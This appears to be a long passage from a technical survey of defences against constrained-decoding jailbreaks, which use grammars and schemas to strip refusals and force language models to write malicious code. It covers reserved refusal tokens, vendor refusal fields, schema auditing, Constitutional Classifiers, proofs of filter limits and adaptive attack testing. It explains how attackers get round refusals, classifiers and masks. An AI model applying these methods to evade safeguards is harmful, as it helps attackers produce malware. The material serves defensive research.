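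The newest evidence on output constraints does not settle the matter. Zhang, Lu and Li's adaptive attacker queried the model again after every round of tightening, but they scored only the last response, whereas an attacker would keep a success from any round. Under an ordinary Python grammar, CodeShield's version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave harmful output 5.6% of the time. Ten independent attempts per request with that grammar could succeed at least once on only 5.6% of requests, if the same requests succeed every time, or on as many as 44%, if every request carries the same risk. Counting the requests that succeeded at least once in the researchers' three runs would narrow this range.

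A provider might try to prevent lucky draws by always choosing the most likely token. Hughes and colleagues found that an attacker then gained very little by repeating the same request over 500 attempts. But the model would have only one answer for each request and constraint, as in the first row of the table, so the attacker could forbid that answer and ask again. Randomness makes tightening the constraint in this way less effective, but it helps an attacker who repeats the same request. Hosted services can at least notice 50 nearly identical malicious requests from one account, while someone who runs the model at home can make as many attempts as the hardware allows.

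### Decoys that look real

Repeated attempts are useful only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. This is easy with honeypot code, because an attacker who asked for a program that steals passwords can tell that a sorting program is something else.

Honey encryption hides from an attacker whether a guess has succeeded. Juels and Ristenpart designed it for data protected by weak keys, such as passwords (*Honey Encryption*, 2014). If a four-digit code protects an ordinary encrypted message, a thief can try all 10,000 codes, and the one that produces readable text must be right. With honey encryption, wrong codes also produce believable messages, so the thief ends up with 10,000 candidates and no obvious way to choose.

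*How Much Does GenoGuard Really "Guard"?* (2019), a study of encrypted genetic data, explains that the method depends on an encoder fitted to the kind of message it protects. The encoder turns the message into a random-looking number called a seed, and ordinary encryption then protects the seed. The encoder assigns more seeds to more common messages. A wrong key produces an essentially random seed, which therefore decodes to a given message about as often as that message occurs in real life.

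The best defender in the game similarly places harmless code in proportion to harmful code, so in both cases the decoys follow the same distribution as what they protect. But honeypot code has to be inseparable from harmful code under a grammar that the attacker writes in advance, while a honey message has to fool someone who is already reading it.

Decoys that passed both tests would make repeated attempts take much more work. Suppose 2% of a model's programs are harmful and the attacker uses a checker that recognises all of them. If the checker also wrongly accepts 1% of the harmless programs, 1,000 attempts produce 20 real successes and about 10 false ones. If the harmless programs were convincing enough that it accepted half of them, the 20 successes would be mixed with 490 decoys. Hughes and colleagues had some of this trouble even with obvious failures. Their automatic judge sometimes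 mistook a harmless answer for a success and stopped the search too early, so they had to check the results by hand.

Decoys are hard to evaluate because a test with a weak attacker makes them look better than they are. This is a problem for honeywords, fake passwords stored beside the real one. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore calculates how well the strongest possible attacker could pick out the real password, instead of relying on simulated attackers.

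Outside knowledge can also expose a decoy. Jaeger, Ristenpart and Tang (2016) proved in *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* that an attacker with unlimited computing power who obtains a few encryptions of known messages can always recover the protected message. For code, the attacker can check even more simply by running the program on a spare machine.

Convincing decoys would also be worse for honest callers than obvious ones. The rightful owner of a honey-encrypted message who mistypes the password gets a believable wrong message and may not notice. Similarly, a security team whose legitimate request looked malicious may not notice if the model returned a program that seemed right but did not work. The team would find out much sooner if the program did something clearly unrelated, such as sorting a list.

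## Refusals that the caller cannot exclude

A varied fallback has to remain possible under every constraint that a caller might write. The provider of a hosted model runs the decoder, so it can instead offer a reserved refusal, a signal that stays available whatever constraint the caller sets.

In the game, a reserved refusal adds a fixed amount to the harmless side. If the model gives it probability ρ, the attacker's success becomes

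$$\text{success}(C) = \frac{h(C)}{h(C) + s(C) + \rho}$$

If the earlier model, with 90% refusals, 8% harmless code and 2% harmful code, uses the reserved signal for all its refusals, a code-only grammar leaves the harmful share at 2% instead of raising it to 20%. An attacker who also managed to exclude every harmless program would raise the share only to 2/92, or about 2.2%, compared with 100% if the model had no reserved signal.

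These figures assume conditioning, and the guarantee is weaker with masking. If the refusal is a single token that the model can choose at the first step, masking cannot reduce its probability below 90%, but it could turn all of the remaining 10% into harmful code.

### Why an ordinary stop is not enough

A model that recognises a harmful request can't refuse by ending its answer early, because the decoder masks the token that ends the answer until the text satisfies the grammar. If the grammar requires a complete function, the model has to write one.

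Exempting the end token from the mask would cause two other problems. A model sometimes assigns the end token a little probability too early, and without the mask it could end a JSON record before the closing brace. The caller also could not tell whether the model had refused or made a mistake. A separate token that means only "refused" avoids both problems.

### A token outside the grammar

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose such a token in their CCS paper, as one of four possible mitigations. They sketch the idea briefly and do not test it. The decoder would add a refusal token *r* to the valid tokens at every step:

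$$V'_G(y_{<t}) = V_G(y_{<t}) \cup \{r\}$$

A caller could then no longer force text with certainty. If the grammar allows only one token *v*, the decoder now picks it with probability

$$\frac{P(v)}{P(v) + P(r)}$$

Suppose the model gives *v* a probability of one in a million and the refusal token 1%. The decoder refuses 99.99% of the time.

Renormalising can also turn small errors into frequent ones for honest callers. Suppose a schema requires an odd field name to which the model assigns a probability of 1%, and the model mistakenly assigns 0.1% to the refusal token. After renormalising, the caller gets a refusal about 9% of the time. The provider could instead use the refusal token's original probability to decide whether to refuse, then renormalise only the other tokens. That would keep the honest caller's risk at 0.1%, but in the attack example the decoder would write the forced token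 99% of the time. The proposal does not specify which method to use.

The chance of a mistaken refusal also adds up over a long answer. A 0.01% chance of refusing at each of 300 steps would end about 3% of honest answers.

The proposal also includes an audit token, which would flag unsafe content without stopping the answer. The decoder would record the token and continue from the same point in the grammar. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues would also record which tokens the grammar forced and which the model chose. They propose this because an attack can produce the same text as a legitimate safety test, in which a harmful question and its answer appear together for grading. The record would show whether a schema had forced the question into the text.

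A model learns what a new token means only through training. DeRTa trains a model to write "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer, and its training could easily be adapted to use the reserved token instead. The model would then learn to refuse even late in an answer, and the complete refusal would be a single token that no grammar could mask.

With reasoning models, an easier option is to let the model refuse at the end of its reasoning, before any mask applies. Anthropic applies the caller's grammar only to Claude's direct output, and according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, callers cannot switch off that model's preliminary reasoning. That option would not help a model that recognises the harm only halfway through its answer.

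### OpenAI's refusal field

OpenAI has offered a reserved refusal since it introduced schemas as hard constraints in August 2024. If the model refuses an unsafe request, the reply contains a separate field called "refusal" and does not have to match the schema. In OpenAI's sample reply, this field holds a short apology in ordinary English and there is no JSON answer.

OpenAI does not explain how the refusal gets past the mask. There must be some exception, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is a special token or a separate mechanism.

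Giving the model a way to refuse has not been enough to stop attacks. DictAttack uses JSON schemas, the format for which OpenAI documents the refusal field, yet it succeeded against GPT-5 more than 94% of the time. This is probably because the model has little reason to refuse until it has combined the two halves of the request.

It is harder to explain why GPT-5, which can refuse openly, often wrote the empty statement *pass* under a Python grammar in the CodeSpear tests. OpenAI describes the refusal field in its guide to JSON schemas, so perhaps the field does not cover grammars that callers write themselves.

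### Anthropic's refusals

Claude, which the CCS team left out, now accepts schemas as hard constraints. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public test version on November 14, 2025, and the feature became generally available on February 4, 2026. It works with models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5.

Each reply from Claude includes a stop reason, a short code for why the text ended. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the stop reason is "refusal". According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reply may then break the schema, because the refusal message "takes precedence over schema constraints". The 2025 test version had the same rule.

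It is less clear whether the rule that refusals override a schema also covers refusals that Claude itself writes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* assigns the stop reason "refusal" to classifiers, which are separate systems that check the text as the model generates it. It lists the model's own refusals as "standard text responses", which a strict schema excludes.

If only the classifiers' refusals override a schema, a caller can use a schema to exclude Claude's own refusal of any harmful request the classifiers miss, as with any other constrained model. Anthropic could state in one sentence of its documentation whether Claude's own refusals also override a schema. An outsider could test this by taking a request that Claude declines in ordinary text and attaching a schema that allows only a number.

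When a classifier refuses, the service stops generating without needing a token from the model, even if the grammar would not have allowed the answer to end there. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Fable 5 runs classifiers both on the request and during generation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy areas they cover, including a "cyber" category for malware and software that exploits security flaws, which is the most relevant to the attacks that ask for malicious code.

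A classifier can refuse before the model has written anything, or partway through. Anthropic tells callers to discard a partial answer, but an attacker who receives the text as the model writes it will keep whatever has arrived. Stopping partway therefore only limits how much the attacker gets.

Anthropic also uses billing to discourage repeated attempts. Since September 24, 2026, it has charged for some refusals that arrive before any output, in three categories where it measures few false alarms. The cyber category is not one of them, which suggests that false alarms are more common there. So an attacker pays nothing for a malware request that a classifier refuses before any output, though the request still counts towards the limit on how many the account can send.

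### What callers can no longer control

Anthropic has also removed or restricted several features that gave callers control over Claude's answers.

| Feature | Effect on the answer | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | Fixes the first tokens | Error on Claude Fable 5; can cause one on Haiku 5.5 |
| Forcing a tool call | Rules out a reply in ordinary text | Error on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
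| Changing the sampling settings | Makes unlikely tokens more or less likely | Error on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5; can cause one on Haiku 5.5 |
| Negative lookahead in a schema's patterns | Specifies what text must not come next | Error |

Anthropic once encouraged callers to write the start of Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions and enforcing formats such as JSON. The feature also gave attackers an easy way to make Claude's answer begin with agreement. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that builds AI agents, the feature ended with Claude 4.6.

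A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something. When callers could force Claude to make one, it could not reply in words. Newer models can choose between calling a tool and writing ordinary text, so they can refuse. Anthropic presents this only as a change that may break existing code, but it also acts as a safety measure.

The published version of AttackPrefixTree relies on negative lookahead, so it would not run unchanged on Claude, but ordinary regular expressions can do the same job. CodeSpear uses a Python grammar, which has no direct counterpart in Claude's structured outputs because they accept only JSON schemas. OpenAI also accepts whole grammars for tool calls.

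A reserved refusal is still necessary despite these restrictions. Both companies' schemas let a caller limit a field to a fixed list of values, and a list with a single value is enough to force a sentence into the answer. OpenAI's cap of 1,000 such values across a schema does not prevent this. A schema that allows only one number leaves no room for a refusal in words, however simple the schema language is.

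A reserved token would also have to be exempt from every other control over token choice. Some interfaces have a token-bias setting, which lets the caller add a number to a chosen token's score. A large negative number would remove the refusal token as effectively as a mask.

### Software that expects the schema

A reserved refusal is a deliberate exception to the guarantee that every answer will fit the schema, so the calling program has to check for one before it reads the answer. Vercel's guide *Anthropic Messages Structured Outputs with AI Gateway* tells developers who use Claude through the company's service to make this check.

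The check is easy to forget because a refusal does not look like an error. Anthropic returns a refusal with the same code as a successful reply, so a monitoring system that only counts errors misses it. Anthropic also marks a refused request in a batch as "succeeded". In OpenAI's sample refusal, the code for why the text ended is "stop", the same as for a normal answer, so a program has to check the refusal field.

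A program that ignores refusals may also get stuck. Anthropic warns that resending a request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, and that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the caller removes or rewords the part that caused the first one.

Anthropic can automatically retry a refused request on another model so that applications keep working. For some categories it recommends no other model, and the refusal stands. Otherwise the second model receives the same request, so a caller's constraint can apply there too. Safety then depends partly on how the second model behaves under that constraint.

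Even harmless schemas can cause refusals. In 2024, OpenAI suggested adding a field for the model's reasoning to improve the final answer. A developer who uses such a schema with Claude today may get a refusal, because Anthropic treats some requests for step-by-step reasoning as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

### When the attacker runs the decoder

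A refusal token is unmaskable only because the provider's software exempts it from the mask. Someone who runs downloaded weights can remove the exemption, or switch off a classifier that came with the model. They may not even need to remove the exemption, because standard decoding software would mask a new refusal token like any other unless its developers added an exception.

Such an exception would still be useful, because the person who runs an open model is often not the attacker. A company may host one for thousands of customers, any of whom could send a malicious request with a grammar attached. If the common decoding programs kept a refusal available by default, the company would be protected without designing its own defence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues notified the maintainers of XGrammar, one of these programs, who acknowledged the vulnerability.

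Only the model's training can help against an attacker who controls the decoder. A model trained to refuse only with the reserved token would have the same weakness as one trained only on ordinary refusals, because the attacker can mask the token just as a grammar can exclude refusals in words.

CodeShield's ranking, with the reserved refusal at the top, could protect against an attacker who masks the reserved token, because the model would still favour harmless code. A developer who plans to release the weights should test the model with the token masked, as an attacker would run it. Retraining on harmful examples could still undo the protection, as it did with other defences.

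### An open refusal or a silent fallback

On a hosted service, honest callers are much better off with a reserved refusal than with honeypot code. The security company that wants a phishing generator, for example, learns immediately that the service declined, and Anthropic usually names the policy area and explains the refusal. The company can then reword the request, try another model or contact support.

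Attackers also learn from a refusal code that they have failed, and software can detect the code more easily than it can judge whether a program does what they wanted. This is a disadvantage, but probably a small one, because honeypot code also reveals the failure. The benefit is that the provider gets a record of refused requests and can look for accounts that keep sending them.

Anthropic's retry system shows that a provider can openly substitute one answer for another. The reply names the model that produced the answer and marks any point where one model declined and another took over. A provider could treat honeypot code the same way, returning harmless code that fits the caller's grammar and reporting the refusal in a separate field. Programs that need valid code would keep working, and honest callers could see that the model had refused. But a program that never checked the field would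 run the unrelated code, whereas an empty answer would probably cause an error that someone would investigate.

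## Checking the constraint and the finished output

A reserved refusal helps only if the model recognises a harmful request and declines it. A provider can add two checks that do not depend on the model declining. It can inspect the caller's constraint before the model generates any text, and it can run an output filter, a separate system that blocks generated text it classifies as harmful.

### Inspecting the constraint

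Schema auditing means running a safety classifier on the schema that the caller sends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it against their own EnumAttack, which writes the harmful request into the schema in plain words. Auditing with Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, cut the attack's average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9% across three hosted models and five collections of requests.

An attacker facing this auditor would do better without a schema. The auditor inspected only schemas, so it did not check the same requests when they were sent directly, and these succeeded about 21% of the time on average.

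The auditor works independently of the model, so what remains of the attack depends mainly on what the auditor misses:

$$\text{success with auditing} = (1 - \text{detection rate}) \times \text{success without auditing}$$

The detection rate works out to about 97% on AdvBench. On SorryBench, which covers 44 categories of request, it was about 83% for all three models. The auditor seems to use a narrower definition of harm than the people who compiled SorryBench did.

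Auditing the constraint catches far less when the harmful intent is not visible in the schema. In CodeSpear, the constraint is the same Python grammar that an honest developer would send, so an auditor has nothing to find. The malicious request is in the prompt, in plain language, so a prompt filter has a much better chance of catching it.

An auditor could also check what a constraint excludes. The provider can run the parser on a particular refusal to see whether the grammar allows it. If a regular expression describes a whole family of refusals, the provider can test them all at once, because a standard algorithm can determine whether any string matches both a regular expression and a context-free grammar.

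Testing whether a constraint allows a refusal would reveal little about the caller's intentions, because many honest callers use constraints, such as schemas of numbers and dates, that leave no room for one. The test would mainly help a provider identify which requests need a reserved refusal or closer filtering. A series of constraints may be better evidence of intent than a single one, since few honest developers would tighten a grammar ten times in a row to exclude harmless answers.

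### An output filter trained on written rules

An output filter works on the generated text, whatever constraint produced it, and a grammar cannot mask its verdict.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. This list is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave.

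A language model trained only to be helpful then wrote prompts and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks. They used the results to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. When a new threat appears, they can revise the list and generate new training data.

The output classifier has to act before the answer is complete, because users receive the text as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimises

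$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; P(\text{harmful} \mid t_{\le k})\big)$$

where *y* is one for a harmful answer and zero for a harmless one, and *t*<sub>≤k</sub> is the answer up to token *k*. BCE is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The first term, with weight λ, keeps the classifier good at ordinary text prediction. During training, the researchers gradually replace the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far. This matches the way the service works, since it cannot take back a decision to stop.

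To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. The researchers chose this target because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

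Nine reports reached that standard on more than six questions. But many of the high-scoring answers were long, rambling and not very useful, and the automatic grader gave them points anyway. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading, not the filter, was probably the weakest part of their set-up.

Researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the service, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A short program can fit in 128 tokens, so a code filter with the same fault could be nearly useless.

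The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for normal use. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype.

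In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers for a week. Four participants got it to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Participants could quickly learn from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them as attacks came in.

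### The 2026 successor

Some answers look harmful only when read with the request that produced them, but the first system judged requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced both classifiers with one that judges the whole exchange. This increased computation by half, so they then added a smaller classifier that runs first and selects which exchanges the larger one should check.

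In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which reuses the internal states that the guarded model has already computed. It costs almost nothing to run and passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

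| Design | Computing cost of the filter (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

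Anthropic estimates that the final system needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4. The system refuses only one ordinary request in 2,000.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different guarded models and, in some cases, different questions and prizes. Experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort, although no one in the programme did.

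All of these figures are for questions about weapons. Malicious code is probably harder to filter without refusing honest requests, because a program that tests a company's defences can look like one that attacks them. Similarly, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that when an attack produces the same text as a legitimate safety test, a filter that inspects only the finished text must either block the test or let the attack through.

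CodeSpear should be one of the easier attacks for an exchange classifier to detect, because the exchange contains both the plain request and the resulting program. A provider that already runs such a classifier could easily test this.

### Checks after the answer

A provider can also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

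On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is with another classifier, so it does not count harm that both miss. A 1% false-positive rate would also be too high for blocking answers, since it would flag 10,000 out of a million harmless conversations. The flags are more suitable for selecting conversations for further review.

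Self-assessment could be especially useful for constrained output because the provider asks for it in a separate step, where the caller's grammar need not apply. A model that had no way to refuse in its answer could still report that the request was harmful.

These checks help only where the provider runs them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

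### What no grammar or filter can decide

Better training data and larger classifiers can reduce a filter's errors, but no filter can be right about every possible program. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, derive this from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. Let *L(M)* be the set of inputs that a program *M* accepts, and let 𝒫 be a collection of permitted behaviours that some programs have and others lack. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to

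$$\{\, M : L(M) \in \mathcal{P} \,\}$$

To see why in a simpler case, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. For any program A, we could write a second program that runs A in isolation, where it can't touch the files, and then deletes them. The second program deletes the files if and only if A finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

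The theorem limits attackers as well as defenders. A parser can always decide whether a program satisfies a context-free grammar. If such a grammar allowed exactly the programs that delete files, a parser could decide whether any given program deletes files. No algorithm can do that, so no such grammar exists. For the same reason, no grammar can separate all harmful programs from all harmless ones, and no filter for code can be perfect.

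Attackers and defenders can each still succeed if they accept errors of one kind. An attacker can write a grammar that allows only one specific harmful program, which rules out all harmless programs but also every other harmful one. A defender can use a filter that passes only programs from an approved list. It never lets a harmful program through, but it also blocks nearly all harmless ones.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that, strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models, whose answers have a maximum length. Any finite set of programs has a grammar, because the grammar can list every program. But if about 1,000 tokens are possible at each step, there are around 10<sup>900</sup> programs of 300 tokens, too many for anyone to list. Similarly, a computer with 1,000 bits of memory has only 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states,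 so a program that runs for more than 2<sup>1000</sup> steps without new input must be repeating itself and will never finish. In principle, running a program for that many steps would show whether it finishes, but no one could wait that long.

A perfect filter for short programs is possible in theory, but building one by brute force would take an infeasible amount of computation. A filter can still be useful without being perfect. The same theorem applies to virus scanners, and Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as an example of how hard the problem is in practice, yet scanners still catch a great deal of malware. A filter for a language model has to judge the programs the model actually writes, and most of these are much easier to judge than the strange ones in proofs.

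A second result in the same paper does hold for answers of limited length. If the model can write in any code a user specifies and the filter inspects only the answer, any text could stand for any other. A filter that must block harmful content in every code therefore has to block everything or nothing. The result does not cover filters that also use the request or the model's internal states, as the researchers acknowledge, and Anthropic's 2026 system uses both.

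They also argue that people can assemble something harmful, such as a malicious program, from parts that are each harmless. A filter that judges one answer at a time has no reason to block any of the parts. This argument applies to any filter that permits more than one answer, but the user has to know how the parts fit together. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has in a sense supplied every possible program, but the user still doesn't know how to write one. So the argument matters most for skilled attackers, while Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices.

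### Filters and hard puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, based on how long a filter can afford to run. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of work to solve. In the standard version, the solver must compute

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who has only *n* must start with *r* and square it *t* times, one step after another, and extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle has the primes *p* and *q*, and can replace the huge exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

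For example, take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11. The exponent is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10. The answer is therefore 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes can get the same answer with ten squarings. Ten squarings are quick, but the maker can choose a *t* in the billions with hardly any extra work.

Ball and colleagues construct a language model that finds and solves time-lock puzzles in its prompts. They show that an attacker can write prompts for this model whose harmful content stays hidden until someone solves the puzzle. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones while running much faster than the model.

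The proof assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights or internal states. The first assumption is realistic, since few providers would pay for a filter as expensive as the model itself. The second does not hold for Anthropic's probe. Ball and colleagues also admit that the model in the proof is contrived, but they reply that security flaws which look contrived sometimes turn out to be real. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that used a supposedly theoretical weakness to steal more than $60 million.

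If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, the assumption about speed is unnecessary, and even much slower filters fail. But a model that secretly cooperates with attackers is a bigger problem than a weak filter.

Ball and colleagues' result for output filters allows the filter more computing time than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognise. The proof defines harm through an "oracle", an imaginary judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and constructs it so that recognising a harmful answer requires solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A program that collects passwords and sends them to a stranger is much closer to that case.

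They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They prove only that no efficient external filter works for *some* models and some kinds of harm. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it is little help in estimating how often a filter will fail when an ordinary model receives a plainly worded request.

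### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

A defence can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it does not enforce the definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested enforcement alone by defining an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple". That definition could not be wrong, so any failure would be a failure of enforcement.

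Researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and tested three models with about seven billion parameters each. Without a defence, the models avoided the word only 11% to 15% of the time. After training with DPO, the method that CodeShield also uses, all three avoided it every time on ordinary test questions.

The researchers then searched automatically for strings of characters that would make the model say "purple" when added to a question. With these strings, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. After further training on ten such strings, the model avoided the word 100% of the time on new strings made for its earlier version, but only between 0% and 8.7% of the time on strings made for the new version. Rewording each question before it reached the model also seemed to work almost perfectly, until the researchers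 designed an attack that took the rewording into account.

A filter that blocks any output containing "purple" is robust against all of this. Constrained decoding would also work, with a regular expression that matches only texts without the word. Attackers use the same mechanism to exclude refusals, and here it would perfectly enforce a rule that safety training failed to enforce. It works in both cases because the unwanted text can be recognised from its characters, which is rarely true of harmful text.

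Kim and colleagues found that output filtering also "essentially 'solves'" existing safety benchmarks. A developer can use the benchmark's own test for harm as the filter, which removed more than 90% of the toxic output on some benchmarks. But the researchers found severe flaws in the benchmarks' definitions, so a defence could get an excellent score and still let through a lot of harmful output. The auditor that missed about 17% of the SorryBench schemas and the grader that rewarded long answers also reflect problems of definition.

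Later researchers have mostly agreed that definitions are a weak point. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers disagree on how a model should behave, and that some benchmarks count respect for copyright as a security property. It also warns that the language models used as judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. The judge in the CodeSpear tests was much more accurate, at least on the sample the researchers checked by hand.

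*Position* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that research on attacks and defences made little progress even when models had one clear task, such as labelling images, and that general-purpose language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

A simple test like the Purple Problem is more informative when a defence fails than when it passes. A method that cannot keep one word out of the output is unlikely to keep out malicious code, but success with one word would prove little about harm in general. Researchers could build a similar test for output constraints by training a model to refuse requests for programs that print "purple", attaching a Python grammar, and running the resulting programs to count how many print it. They would not need a judge model, so every failure would be a failure of enforcement.

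## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Tests of defences against output constraints can mislead in the same way as the ordinary tests in the Purple Problem, because a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak.

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models. They argue that a test should assume the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. This is realistic for CodeShield, because its developers have released the code and the trained model has no secret key to keep an attacker out.

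A fixed set of attacks doesn't test a defence against an attacker who adapts, because the attacks usually predate the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Only the threat model, which specifies what an attacker can see and do, limits the attacker. If the developers change the defence, the attacker may study the new version too.

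The same paper explains how to combine several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool an image classifier on half of the test images, but on opposite halves. Reporting only one of them gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. For *n* test cases and a set 𝒜 of attacks, the fair success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} w(a, i)$$

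where *w*(*a*, *i*) is one if attack *a* works on case *i* and zero otherwise. A case can be an image or a malicious request.

### Thirteen image defences

Between 2017 and 2020, adaptive testing of new image-recognition defences went from almost unheard of to nearly universal. To check whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They got past all 13 using existing techniques, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Twelve of the 13 teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

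Two of the 13 defences resemble CodeShield in relying on variety. One trains a group of classifiers together and rewards them for differing in how they rank the wrong answers. An image that fools one classifier should then be less likely to fool the rest. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attack. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time.

| Change to the attack (each adds to the ones above) | Accuracy of the defended classifiers |
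|---|---|
| None (10 small steps, as published) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

Most of the drop came from running the attack properly. The original paper's list of attacks was less thorough than it looked. Three of them used nearly the same method and stopped after ten steps, so if one failed, the other two were likely to fail as well.

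The other defence uses error-correcting codes, a technique from telecommunications. Each class of image gets a codeword of zeros and ones, and a separate classifier predicts each digit. The system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted digits, so it should still pick the right class when a few digits are wrong. Its developers reported 57% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range.

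They also reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half of its range. That cannot be right, because changes of this size can turn every image into the same plain grey, leaving the classifier to guess. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack must have malfunctioned, and traced the fault to a chain of calculations that lost numerical precision, so the attack could not compute which way to change the pixels.

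Fixing this brought the accuracy below 20%. The researchers then brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarting the attack five times, and counting a success at any step instead of only the last.

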